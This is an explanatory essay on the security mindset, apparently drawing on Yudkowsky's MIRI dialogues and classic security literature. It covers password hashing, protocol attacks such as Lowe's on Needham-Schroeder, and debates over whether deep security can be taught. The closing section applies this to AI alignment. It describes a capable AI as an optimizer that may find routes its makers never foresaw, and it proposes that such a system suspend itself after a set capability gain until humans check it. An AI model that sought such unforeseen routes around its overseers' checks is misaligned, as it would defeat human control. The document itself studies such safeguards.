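# Security mindset and ordinary paranoia in defending against intelligent adversaries

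## Accidents, adversaries and the words used for defences

Security mindset is a term from computer security for the habit of noticing how somebody could make a system fail. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave the best-known description of it in *The Security Mindset* (2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used the term in a 2017 fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, published by MIRI. The dialogue divides the habit into two skills: imagining attacks and blocking each one, and the harder skill of designing a system whose safety rests on fewer assumptions. By then engineers had been working on the underlying problem for about half a century, since strangers began to share one computer.

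Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a programme for speeding up defensive and decentralised technology, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In a decentralised project, such as a public blockchain or much open-source software, no single body can control the code, rules or operation. A company can hire a few people with the security mindset and let them veto bad designs. A decentralised project may have nobody with such a veto, so it is particularly important there whether that mindset can be built into the design itself.

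### Random inputs and chosen ones

Programmers already work hard to stop their programs from crashing, so it is not obvious that security needs a separate craft. In the MIRI dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional, the philanthropist asks why keeping intruders out should be different from preventing crashes, and the professional answers with a calculation.

Suppose a system accepts one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 binary digits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the system do something its designer never intended. That is more bad inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in every 10²³⁰⁰. If inputs arrive at random, a billion a second, the average wait for the first bad one is 10²²⁹¹ seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A test rig running at a billion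 inputs a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ inputs, and the chance that any of them was bad would be about one in 10²²⁷³.

An attacker who understands the system chooses the input deliberately. One example is the buffer overflow, a classic flaw that also comes up in the dialogue. A program sets aside a fixed space in memory for incoming text, but the programmer forgets to check the text's length. The attacker sends a longer text, and the excess overwrites a nearby piece of memory that holds the address the program will jump to next. By working out which characters land on that address, the attacker decides where the program goes. Random text would almost never put a useful address there, but the attacker may need only one attempt.

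The philanthropist concludes that the programmer is in a battle of wits with someone who may be cleverer, and the professional calls this almost right. If a system has no misbehaving states, the attacker's intelligence is irrelevant. If it does have them, the trouble is that something is selecting for them, whether or not it means harm. Yudkowsky calls this optimization. An optimizer, in this sense, is any process, human or machine, that searches for particular outcomes and so finds rare states that chance would almost never reach. For example, a padlock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if the shackle gives slightly whenever a wheel reaches its right digit, someone who tests the wheels one by one needs at most 40 tries. A motor and a pressure sensor could do the same without understanding locks.

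The numbers in the kilobyte example are assumed, and ordinary inputs are not uniformly random. People paste whole documents into a surname field, and files arrive cut off halfway. Accidents like these cluster around certain bad inputs, so those inputs turn up far sooner than 10²²⁹¹ seconds. The professional in the dialogue also notes that the one-kilobyte limit is itself an assumption worth questioning, since an attacker may send a megabyte. The example still supports the narrower claim that years of trouble-free use are very weak evidence about what a deliberate search would find.

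Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made that claim earlier, without the arithmetic. They wrote that errors that open an unwanted way in do not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper ways in. They added that many widely used systems of their day had features to stop users from making mistakes, but that these features were no evidence of security. Preventing every unauthorised use is a "negative" requirement, because proving that a system meets it would require showing that every possible threat had been anticipated.

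### Satan's computer

Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, two Cambridge computer scientists, gave this contrast a lasting name in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove who they are or agree on a secret key. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after publication. Anderson and Needham explained that an opponent may control the network that carries the messages. Such a network is Satan's computer, about the most obstructive computer anyone could build, because it gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Most engineers deal only with Murphy's computer, named after the proverb that whatever can go wrong will.

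Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, described the contrast as a scale of difficulty. An ordinary program has to do its job, and a reliable one has to keep doing it despite random faults. A secure program has to do it while an intelligent opponent repeatedly tries to cause the worst failure at the worst time.

An attacker may need very little to defeat a defence, as a fraud on one of Britain's largest banks shows. The bank wanted its cash machines to work at night, while its central computers were busy, so it wrote each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key to check it. A man with a card-encoding machine found that he could put somebody else's account number on his own card and withdraw their money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others. At least two criminal trials followed, and the bad publicity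 led the bank to check every withdrawal online. The fraud worked without anyone breaking the encryption because nothing on the card tied the PIN to the account, a flaw that honest customers would never have discovered.

A gap of this kind is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use, like a window latch that looks shut but is not. Anderson and Needham had found from surveys of banking systems and utility meters that most real security failures were opportunistic and resulted from blunders in design and management.

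Other flaws were much harder to find. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder proposed a way for two parties, Alice and Bob, to verify each other's identity using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob but only Bob can read it.

1. Alice locks her name and a fresh random number for Bob and sends them to him.
2. Bob opens the message, adds a random number of his own, and sends both numbers back, locked for Alice.
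3. Alice opens that message and returns Bob's number, locked for Bob.

Each has now shown that they can open the other's messages. Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe found an attack on the protocol. Suppose Alice starts an exchange with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie opens her first message, locks the contents for Bob, and sends them to him, posing as Alice. Bob's reply is locked for Alice, so Charlie cannot read it, but he can pass it to her. Alice takes it for Charlie's answer, opens it, and returns Bob's number, locked for Charlie. Charlie sends the number to Bob, who then believes he is talking to Alice. The repair was to put the parties' names in the messages.

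Whether this was an error depends on the *threat model*, a statement of who may attack, what they want and what they can do. A lock may be enough against a passing burglar, but a householder who fears a former lodger has to change it, since the lodger may have kept a key. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, points out that the 1978 paper assumed an intruder who could copy, alter, replay and forge any message on the network but was not himself a recognised user. Charlie is a recognised user. Paulson knew Needham and recalls that he was "jolly annoyed" to hear the protocol called broken, although Needham's own paper with Anderson lists it among the protocols with serious errors. Both views seem fair,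 because the protocol did what its designers had promised, but that promise was too narrow for any network that a dishonest person can join, as is normal on a public blockchain.

A change of threat model can also make a defence inadequate, even if the system stays the same. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. An attacker who must type each guess at a terminal, at five seconds a guess, needs about 26 days to try them all. A computer that can try a million a second needs less than half a second.

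### Four more terms

The *attack surface* of a system is every part of it that an attacker can reach or influence. For a house, this means the doors, the windows and the neighbour who keeps the spare key. NIST defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Designers can easily miss some of these points. Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment electricity meter that took tokens bought in a shop. The makers had protected the amount of money recorded on the token but not the price code, so anyone who could write a token with a price of a fraction of a cent per unit could keep the meter running almost for ever.

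A *fail-safe default* is a rule that refuses whatever nobody has expressly allowed, as a doorman does when he works from a guest list. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this to a list of banned people because its mistakes are easier to notice. Somebody will always forget an entry on either kind of list. A guest left off the guest list complains at the door and the host corrects it the same evening, whereas someone left off the list of banned people walks in and quite possibly nobody notices.

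Refusing access by default is not always safe outside a computer's files. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. The exit must prevent theft but also let people escape a fire, so a door that refused everybody would be deadly. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues on similar grounds that refusing access may no longer be a sufficient rule for connected cars and aircraft. Brakes that wrongly refuse a request may kill someone, while a file server that does so causes a nuisance. The principle still holds for data and money, where a refusal usually causes only delay, though a refused payment can also do harm.

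A *one-way hash* is a calculation that is easy to carry out but very hard to reverse, much as a fingerprint can confirm who somebody is but can't be used to rebuild the person. Systems commonly use it to protect passwords. The system hashes each new password and stores only the result. At the next login it hashes whatever the user types and compares the two results, so a thief who copies the stored file gets nothing that will work as a password. Saltzer and Schroeder described this method in 1975, crediting it to Needham, but warned that a thief only needs to find an input that matches one stolen result, which is easier when people choose weak passwords. In a study they cite of some 300 passwords chosen by users, more than half were either short enough to find by trying every possibility or based on something like the owner's name or telephone number. Half a century later, standards writers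 are still giving the same advice. *Password Storage* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, would forbid servers to support any login method that requires passwords in recoverable form.

*Defence in depth* means using several protective layers in the hope that one will hold if another fails. A jeweller locks the shop door at night and also puts the rings in a safe. *Defence in Depth*, a collection of official definitions compiled by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, includes one from Oman about layers that guard against the failure of a single component, and one from the Philippines that calls for physical, technical and personnel measures. The kinds of measures matter as well as their number, because one event can defeat several layers. If the jeweller keeps the keys to the door and the safe on the same key ring,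 a pickpocket who steals it can get past both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### Ants by post

In 2008 Schneier wrote about a way of noticing how things can be misused, rather than about definitions. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding, instead of ants, a card to fill in with an address so that the company could send some. His friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was struck that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. His second example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier linked to its owner, who paints it on valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

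Nothing malfunctions in either story. The company posts the ants it promised, and the liquid identifies the person it is registered to. Each scheme relies on an unwritten assumption, the first that the person filling in the card lives at the address, and the second that the person with the brush owns the vase.

Schneier concluded from this that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make things fail and cannot stop doing so, even in a shop or a polling station. Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time, and one cited Henry Petroski's book *To Engineer Is Human*, which is largely about failure. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, gave what seems the best answer, which is that engineers mostly study failures nobody intends, such as those caused by a gale or a flood, and security people study failures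 somebody causes on purpose. He added that a gale is often orders of magnitude more likely than an attack, so in practice it may be better to listen to the engineer first. His point fairly limits how much weight the security mindset deserves, but it weakens as a system comes to hold more money or secrets, because those attract people who search for weaknesses.

Schneier was unsure how much of the security mindset is innate and how much can be taught. He thought it far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, but he expected that teaching it to designers would do much to make future systems more secure. He was therefore curious about an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it. Kohno's students posted security reviews of everyday things such as pill boxes, traffic lights and dormitory rooms. One student had collected her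 car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and then worked out how a thief might do the same.

Schneier's essay ends by saying that anyone can exercise the security mindset by looking at the world from an attacker's side and asking how to get round a given device. The mindset could still be hard to teach if more people can answer that question when asked than think to ask it themselves, and Schneier's examples are about asking it unprompted. He offered no measurements, only the students' blog and his own impression of the people he had worked with.

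## The argument that there are two kinds of defence

Schneier's stories about the ant farm and SmartWater are about thinking of attacks. Yudkowsky regards that ability as only the easier half of the security mindset. In his dialogue published by MIRI, a security professional named Coral calls this half, which includes blocking each imagined attack, "ordinary paranoia". Amber, a philanthropist, later proposes "deep security" for the harder half, which Coral describes as defending against mistakes in your own assumptions. Coral admits that this is a platitude and explains it mainly through one example, a file of passwords.

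### Seven keys and a hash

The simplest way for a computer to check passwords is against a file listing every user's name and password. An ordinary paranoid realizes that somebody may try to read this file, so he first hides it in a specially protected area of the disk. Coral objects that the system's security then depends on nobody reading the file. The special code that guards it runs less often than the rest of the system, so its bugs are more likely to have gone unnoticed, and there may be ways of getting data off the disk that bypass that code.

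Amber suggests encrypting the password file. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and whoever steals the file may be able to steal the key. Amber answers that the thief now has to steal two things. Coral asks why Amber should stop at two, when she could encrypt the key, hide the second key in a third place, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places. Amber feels that this would be silly but can't say why.

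The seventh key adds very little protection because the thefts are not independent. An attacker who already has the encrypted file and the first hidden key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which will reveal the other keys too. This is a common-cause failure, like the loss of the jeweller's key ring. The seventh key may also do harm, because each hiding place needs more code, and that code may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

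Coral's solution is the one-way hash, which lets the computer check a password without keeping it. Amber concludes that the better defence is the one that makes the system simpler. Coral calls this almost right, but says the hash simplifies the reasoning about the system rather than the system itself. However many keys Amber hides, her system can still reconstruct every password, because it does so in normal operation, and an attacker who probes it long enough may trigger that at the wrong moment. A system that stores only hashes can't reconstruct passwords, so nobody needs to work out whether an attacker could make it do so.

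Besides hashing the passwords, Coral would have the file system refuse to show the password file, in case the hash function has a flaw. She would also add a *salt*, a random value that the system mixes into each password before hashing it, in case some users choose weak passwords. Hiding the file was the ordinary paranoid's first idea, and Coral keeps it as a second line of defence. She accepts fallbacks as long as they do not make the system harder to understand or enlarge its attack surface. But she wants one main defence that should simply work, and she does not believe that several weak ones can replace it. If an amateur encrypted a message with twenty ciphers of his own invention, one after another, on the theory that they can't all be bad, Coral expects that an intern at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, would break them all in an afternoon.

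She adds that two true assumptions are better than one false one. Ranking designs therefore means judging how likely each assumption is to be true, not just counting assumptions.

Password rules are her main example of a shallow defence. A rule that requires a capital letter, a digit and a punctuation mark is meant to stop people from choosing "rainbow", but they choose "rA1nbow!" instead, and the rule may reject a long and much less predictable string of ordinary words. Hiding the characters as users type guards against someone reading over their shoulders, but it also makes long passwords harder to enter. Some users therefore type the password into the browser's address bar, where they can see it, and copy it across, by which time the browser may have sent it to a search company.

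### Mail to nowhere

Companies often send email that they do not want answered, such as flight delay notices, and some used to give the sender's address as donotreply@donotreply.com. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, described the result in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, which he posted on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) in response to Schneier's essay. Somebody registered the domain donotreply.com and began to receive everything that people and machines sent there, including "bounces", the notices that mail systems return when they cannot deliver a message. Some bounces contained a copy of the original message, and these copies included bank account statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

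Felten reasoned that the companies must have known they did not own the domain, and so must have considered mail sent to it a "harmless failure", something that goes wrong without hurting anyone. They could have avoided trouble by thinking carefully about what such mail might contain. They could also have decided that sending mail to a stranger's domain was bad, whatever the mail contained, and stopped it. Felten commented that "the first way protects you if you're clever; the second way always protects you."

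Yudkowsky reuses the example and that sentence, and has Coral say that the second way belongs to the deeper half of the mindset. She doesn't know what happens to a bounced email and would rather not have to study it, so she looks for ways to make the question unimportant. Perhaps the notice need not bounce, or the bounce need not contain the original text. Perhaps the company should control the address, or keep bank details out of ordinary email. She does not claim to have foreseen that someone would register the domain.

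Coral treats crashes in the same way. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, regard any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. An ordinary paranoid would point out that a crash is less serious than a theft and ask for proof that a thief could use the bug. Coral takes the crash itself as proof that the code does things its programmers believed it could not do, and nobody knows what else it may do.

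"Always" is too strong, though. A team that chases every oddity will finish very little, and Felten conceded that not all harmless failures lead to big trouble. But in this case the second way would have taken almost no effort because, as one reader of the CITP post hinted, the internet's standards had for years reserved certain names, including any ending in ".invalid", so that nobody can register them.

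Another reader gave an example in which the faulty assumption is harder to see. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. A programmer can safely ignore the chance that the same string will appear inside the attachment. But suppose the program builds the string from the machine's serial number, the time and a counter. Someone who knows these can predict the string and plant it in a file, and by the reader's rough figures the chance of a match rises from one in 2¹⁹² to one in 100. The programmer's calculation was correct, but it assumed that nobody could predict the string.

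### A safety story in numbers

When Amber asks how someone might learn deep security, Coral offers a method that she says will probably not work. The person would write down their safety story, which is the chain of reasoning behind their belief that the system is secure. They would then ask whether it includes all the factual assumptions, and whether they really believe those assumptions.

The difficult part is stating the assumptions as neutral facts, without mentioning what you want to happen. Amber proposes that the login system keeps attackers out, which is only a hope. "Nobody can guess the password" is another, so Coral asks why Amber believes it. Amber answers that the password is too hard to guess, and then that it has enough entropy, but "too" and "enough" still depend on what she wants. (A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to predict as 50 tosses of a fair coin.) Coral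 supplies two statements, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total. She then breaks the second into three smaller assumptions, that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so 300,000 connections each making one guess a second would make about 7.8 × 10¹¹ guesses, somewhat under a trillion. Fifty coin tosses have 2⁵⁰ possible results, or about 1.13 × 10¹⁵. If every password is equally likely, the attacker's chance of finding a given one is the ratio of these numbers, about 0.07%.

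Now suppose the attacker gets a copy of the file of hashes. He no longer needs the login page, because he can hash each guess on his own computers and compare the result with the file. His speed depends on his equipment and on how much computation the hash function requires. The assumed rates in the table are a trillion guesses a second for a fast function and a million for one designed to be slow.

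| Where the guessing happens | Guesses per second | Result for a 50-bit password |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, for 30 days | 300,000 | 0.07% chance of success |
| Attacker's own computers, fast hash | 10¹² | every possibility tried in about 19 minutes |
| Attacker's own computers, slow hash | 10⁶ | every possibility tried in about 36 years |

The passwords are the same in all three rows, and nobody has found a flaw in the hash function in any of them. The change is in an assumption that Coral never wrote down, that every guess has to pass through the login system. Her three smaller statements are about attempts to log in, so they don't cover an attacker who doesn't need to log in. With a fast hash, he uses up the allowance of a trillion guesses in the first second.

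Hashing replaces the assumption that nobody will ever read the file with the assumption that whoever reads it cannot make enough guesses. Whether that second assumption holds depends on how long each guess takes, so a deliberately slow hash is part of the main defence. The salt matters too. Suppose a site has a million users with 50-bit passwords and does not use salts. The attacker can compare each hashed guess with all million entries at once, so he should need only about 1.1 billion guesses to find somebody's password. Even if a slow hash limits him to a million guesses a second, that takes about 19 minutes. With a different salt for each user, he must attack each account separately, and the expected wait goes back to decades.

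In practice, the assumption that a password has 50 bits of entropy is the more likely one to fail. The login-page attack guesses a 30-bit password in about an hour. Coral wants websites to measure entropy instead of requiring punctuation, but John Maxwell, a reader, pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, that a website can't do this reliably. He imagined a program that picks a random string of six to twenty letters and digits. Its output is extremely hard to predict, yet it could in principle produce "aaaaaaaaaa", and a server that receives only those ten letters can't determine how the user chose them. Entropy is a property of how a password is chosen, so to guarantee 50 bits, a site would have to choose the passwords for its users. Five words drawn at random from a list of 2,048 would give 55 bits, while four would give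 only 44.

### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and the principles of 1975

Long before computers, people designed defences to work even if the enemy already had what the defenders hoped to hide. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris, listed six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Many soldiers have to know how an army's cipher works, and sooner or later the enemy will capture one of them or his manual. If safety depends only on a short key, the army can change the key the same day, whereas replacing the whole system could take years.

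In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory, also assumed that the enemy knows the system in use. He proved that a cipher can be perfectly secret if its key is random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power then learns nothing from the encrypted text except perhaps its length. The proof assumes nothing about the enemy's skill or machines, but the keys must be handled more carefully. During the Second World War the Soviet Union issued some supposedly single-use keys twice, which let American codebreakers read part of its traffic.

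Saltzer and Schroeder extended this thinking from ciphers to whole computer systems. Besides fail-safe defaults, they recommended in their 1975 paper *economy of mechanism*, which means keeping the design small and simple enough to inspect line by line, and *open design*, which is Kerckhoffs's rule applied to software. *Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the access that the job requires. They also recommended *separation of privilege*, which means requiring two keys for access, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Their reason was that different people or organisations could hold the two keys, so no single accident or breach of trust would be enough to compromise the system. Amber's scheme also uses several keys, but it lacks this protection because all seven are on the same disk.

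Nearly all the engineering in Yudkowsky's dialogue was thus already known, and he does not claim otherwise. Coral says that security professionals already count thinking like the donotreply.com example as part of the security mindset, and that the only unconventional thing in her account is treating ordinary paranoia as a separate, intermediate skill. Yudkowsky's useful addition is a warning that people who are good at inventing and blocking attacks can mistake this for the whole job. The exercise with neutral statements is a practical way to guard against that mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder described properties that anyone can look for in a system, whereas Yudkowsky describes a talent in the designer that few people have. This difference matters a great deal for a project without a central authority, because its members can write a principle into their rules and check each other's code against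 it, but they can't do the same with a talent.

### One skill or two

Amber objects that Coral's solutions may be cleverer than her own without being of a different kind. Maxwell, too, guessed that ordinary and extraordinary paranoia lie on a continuum. In a computer security course he had recently taken, the exam scores formed a single hump, and he would have expected two if people either had the ability or lacked it. He also thought that most insecure software comes from organisations without even ordinary paranoia. At one company where he had worked, an engineer used the standard function for printing text on a web page instead of the special version that removes anything a browser might run as code, and an attacker exploited this. A simple search of the code for the standard function would have found the mistake, but nobody had run one.

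Coral replies to Amber that real categories are often fuzzy, but that deep ideas, which simplify the explanation of why a system is safe, are still rarer and come from fewer people. This doesn't answer Maxwell, since the best ideas on any continuum are also rare. One class's exam results are weak evidence too, because an exam can test knowledge of known flaws without testing the ability to redesign a system.

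The distinction holds up better for defences than for people. For any design, one can ask what happens if a particular assumption is false. An attacker who reads the disk gets every password immediately if they are protected by seven hidden keys, but still has a lot of work to do if they are stored as salted hashes. Maxwell's web page shows the same difference. Searching the code for the unsafe function is a good precaution, but someone has to repeat it whenever the code changes. If the company made the standard function safe, it would no longer matter whether an engineer remembered the special one. Someone of ordinary ability could learn to ask for the second kind of fix, and it would still differ in kind from the first.

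### Claims that nobody can refute

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that when people tell others they must take a precaution, no observation can prove them wrong. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but nothing we observe can show that it is secure, since a break-in may still come later. Suppose an expert says that a measure is necessary, meaning that systems without it are insecure. To refute him, someone would have to find a system that lacks the measure and show that it is secure, which is impossible. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even this does not show that the password was secure. The claim that a measure is sufficient, however, can be refuted by a single successful attack on a system that has it.

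Precautions therefore accumulate, because new attacks can always justify adding more and no evidence can justify removing any. Eventually the advice may become impossible to follow. Someone who obeyed the rule to use a different 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, including which password goes with which account. Herley compares this to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

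Coral makes this sort of claim when she says that people without the security mindset always fail at security if the system is at all complex. She gives no time limit, so a complex system that has survived is not a counterexample, because it may not have failed yet. Herley also uses the password file as an example. If designers assume that an attacker can't do something, the first attacker who does it will prove them wrong, but if they assume that he can read the file of hashes, no event will ever show that they were too cautious. Deep security largely consists of replacing assumptions that an attacker can't do something with assumptions that he can, so Herley's ratchet fully applies to it.

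Three replies together answer much of the objection. First, a safety story is a claim about what is sufficient. Coral's neutral statements imply that an attack will succeed with a probability below 0.1%, and a run of successful attacks while those statements held would refute her. Second, Herley allows that a claim of improvement becomes testable once it includes the conditions under which the measure should make a difference. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks, so the useful comparison is between sinking ships. For hashing, that means comparing sites whose password files have leaked. Third, Herley considers waste more tolerable when it happens once, as with the formal analysis of a cryptographic method, than when it recurs, as with password rules. Programmers set up hashing once, with occasional updates, but every user has to cope with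 the punctuation rule at every site. This supports Coral's preference for the hash without assuming that the hash is necessary.

### Living with insecure systems

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota and former cryptographer, doubts that most organisations need deep security. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he asked why none of the giant computer disasters that experts had predicted for decades had happened. He answered that people can't build secure systems and couldn't live with them if they did, because they insist on more flexibility than formal systems allow, but that other institutions make up for the insecurity. A forged signature on a fax rarely does much damage, because the fax is usually one step in a transaction that also involves meetings, phone calls and bank transfers. Electronic voting machines were all suspect, so election officials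 were adding paper records that they could audit. He recommended slowing things down, keeping logs that intruders can't erase, and "building dirty", so that attackers find a system confusing.

Nearly a decade later he went further, saying in an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that cybersecurity had "simply not been very important". Programmers had known for years how to eliminate buffer overflows and had not done so, and the economy had carried on. He thought businesses should concentrate on ordinary precautions and on backups that are hard to corrupt. A reader of Yudkowsky's second dialogue made a similar point about banks. They lose some money to fraud each year, reimburse their customers, and spend less on prevention than security experts would like, and it isn't obvious that this is a mistake. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, responded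 to Odlyzko's essay *Cybersecurity is not very important* with a note of the same title, in which he wrote that he agreed with Odlyzko more than he disagreed.

Coral concedes part of this. She says that fixing bugs as they appear is probably the best use of limited resources if a product is not connected to the internet, handles no money or valuable data, and can't injure anyone. In the second dialogue she asks whether the company limits the cash at risk on any one day, and whether it checks its electronic records against paper receipts. Odlyzko recommends measures of this kind. They can also be deep in Yudkowsky's sense, because a daily limit on losses works even if nobody foresaw the attack.

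The disagreement is therefore mostly about which systems can rely on outside help. Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, accepted that the world had coped so far but worried that this would change as computers act on their own and control physical things, because failures would then kill people as well as compromise data. Odlyzko also assumed that attackers are human, make mistakes, and need accomplices to launder money, which may not remain true. His argument fits decentralised projects worst. A public blockchain generally has no bank to reverse a payment and no clerk to notice something odd, so the code has to provide much of the protection that he left to institutions.

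Schneier (2015), in *Mickens on Security*, quotes the computer scientist James Mickens's joking argument against going beyond ordinary precautions. Mickens says your adversary is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or not Mossad. In his view, a good password will probably stop an adversary who isn't Mossad, and nothing will stop Mossad. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that making spies work for their data restrains them, that their techniques eventually reach criminals, and that ordinary companies increasingly hold things that spies want. These are fair objections, and the second seems the most important, since it means that attacks only states could once carry out can become ordinary.

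### What the dialogues assert without data

Yudkowsky's second dialogue focuses more on people than on passwords. Amber has invested in a company that has raised a hundred million dollars to build drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. She worries that someone will trick the drones into handing out money. The head of the project, Mr Topaz, answers that of course nobody is going to program them to give money to just anyone. Coral concludes that he lacks even ordinary paranoia, and explains why she thinks the project is doomed. Her explanation depends on several factual claims, which she supports with anecdotes and inferences but no measurements.

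She says that deep security is rare, citing the many prosperous websites that require punctuation in passwords. She takes this to show that their chief executives had no one around them with both the knowledge and the standing to object. Maxwell gave a more mundane explanation: a programmer can add a punctuation check in a few minutes, entropy is hard to measure, and most of these companies had little reason to care. Both explanations fit the evidence. A better test is to ask programmers to store passwords and see what they do, as researchers have since done.

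Coral also says that both halves of the mindset are separate from general intelligence and programming ability, since otherwise the internet would be far more secure than it is. This inference is weak because very able programmers will produce insecure software if their employer rewards them for finishing early. We therefore can't tell from the state of the internet whether programmers lack the talent to make it secure or the incentive.

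Coral knows of exercises for ordinary paranoia, such as an exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, which students could pass only by finding a way to cheat. For deep security she has only the exercise with neutral statements, and when Amber asks whether it works, Coral says she is "wildly guessing". A commenter who had discussed the dialogue with Yudkowsky before publication agreed that Yudkowsky had given little evidence that the skill is often untrainable, and said he had meant to draw attention to the hypothesis without defending it in detail.

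She next claims that nobody can add security to a finished product, and that everything an attacker can reach, and everything those parts interact with, has to be robust from the start. She expects a careful project in new territory to take at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer if that is less, because a team with a fast and careful method can always go faster by leaving out the care. Maxwell offered two counterexamples. PayPal, the online payment company, succeeded largely because it learned to fight fraud, which its founders had not expected to be a problem. And the designers of Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments, do not need every program to be robust, because a break-in to one compartment should not spread to the rest. Another commenter replied that Qubes can't protect valuable data from a flaw in the program that handles it,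 and that its leaders had made security a main goal before they wrote any code. Qubes does refute the claim that every part must be robust. But it is a case of deep security, since its safety rests on a small part that its designers can check. It also doesn't show that anyone can add such a design late.

The most important claim for decentralised projects is that an adviser is not enough. Coral thinks the person with the deeper skill needs at least the status of a cofounder and the trust of the other founders. An adviser whom investors bring in has to win an argument over every inconvenient measure and soon runs out of goodwill. A leader without the skill also can't easily hire someone who has it. Coral borrows this point from the investor Paul Graham, who observed that people with good taste in design recognise it in others, while most chief executives lack it and so can't tell whom to hire.

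The commenters reported mixed experiences. One described a medical equipment company that made a manager its head of security, sent him to training courses and hackers' conferences, and after some years had someone who could judge consultants and hire good people. At another large company, the security staff grew tired of having no influence and left. The first story suggests that an organisation can learn to recognise the skill, and the second supports Coral's point about authority. If she is right, a project in which nobody has a cofounder's authority can't follow her advice.

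Amber asks Coral to give Mr Topaz a few tips anyway, because raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. Coral answers that advice multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1 and tactful advice improves them fivefold, they become 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. For a project that starts with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement raises the chance to about 47%. A graph of the chance against the logarithm of the odds is an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve of the title, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Getting Mr Topaz to 10% would take more than seven fivefold improvements.

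The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky made up the starting odds. Maxwell asks whether Coral could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once. She has never met Mr Topaz, and admits that Amber may have misrepresented him. If there is even a 1% chance that she has misjudged him and his project belongs with those that succeed 15% of the time, its overall chance of success is at least 0.15%, which is 1,500 times her one-in-a-million figure. That chance is still poor, but nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong about him, in which case her advice would be worth giving.

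## Whether the argument applies to AI alignment

Yudkowsky's dialogues are mostly about passwords and drones, but he wrote them with AI alignment in mind, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. He worries about it most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or outdo people at most kinds of thinking. Partway through the first of his dialogues for MIRI, he argues in his own voice that the harder half of the security mindset applies to AGI as well. Like a human attacker, a capable AI is an optimizer. It searches for the best way to reach its goal and may find options its makers never considered.

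### Not having to guess the speed

Yudkowsky had been discussing how to measure improvement inside a growing AI system, so that it would not run unwatched for hours after an overnight breakthrough. The other person thought an AGI was unlikely to gain power that fast. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess, and that code that would hurt people at some speed of improvement is the wrong code, even if the real speed turns out to be lower. He would have the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount, until a programmer had checked its progress.

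Suppose programmers check the system every eight hours. If its measured ability grows by 1% an hour, they will find it about 8% more capable. If its ability doubles every ten minutes, it will have doubled 48 times, growing by a factor of about 280 trillion. A system that suspends itself after a 10% gain should be safe in both cases. In the slow case the programmers arrive before it reaches the limit, and in the fast case it stops after about 80 seconds.

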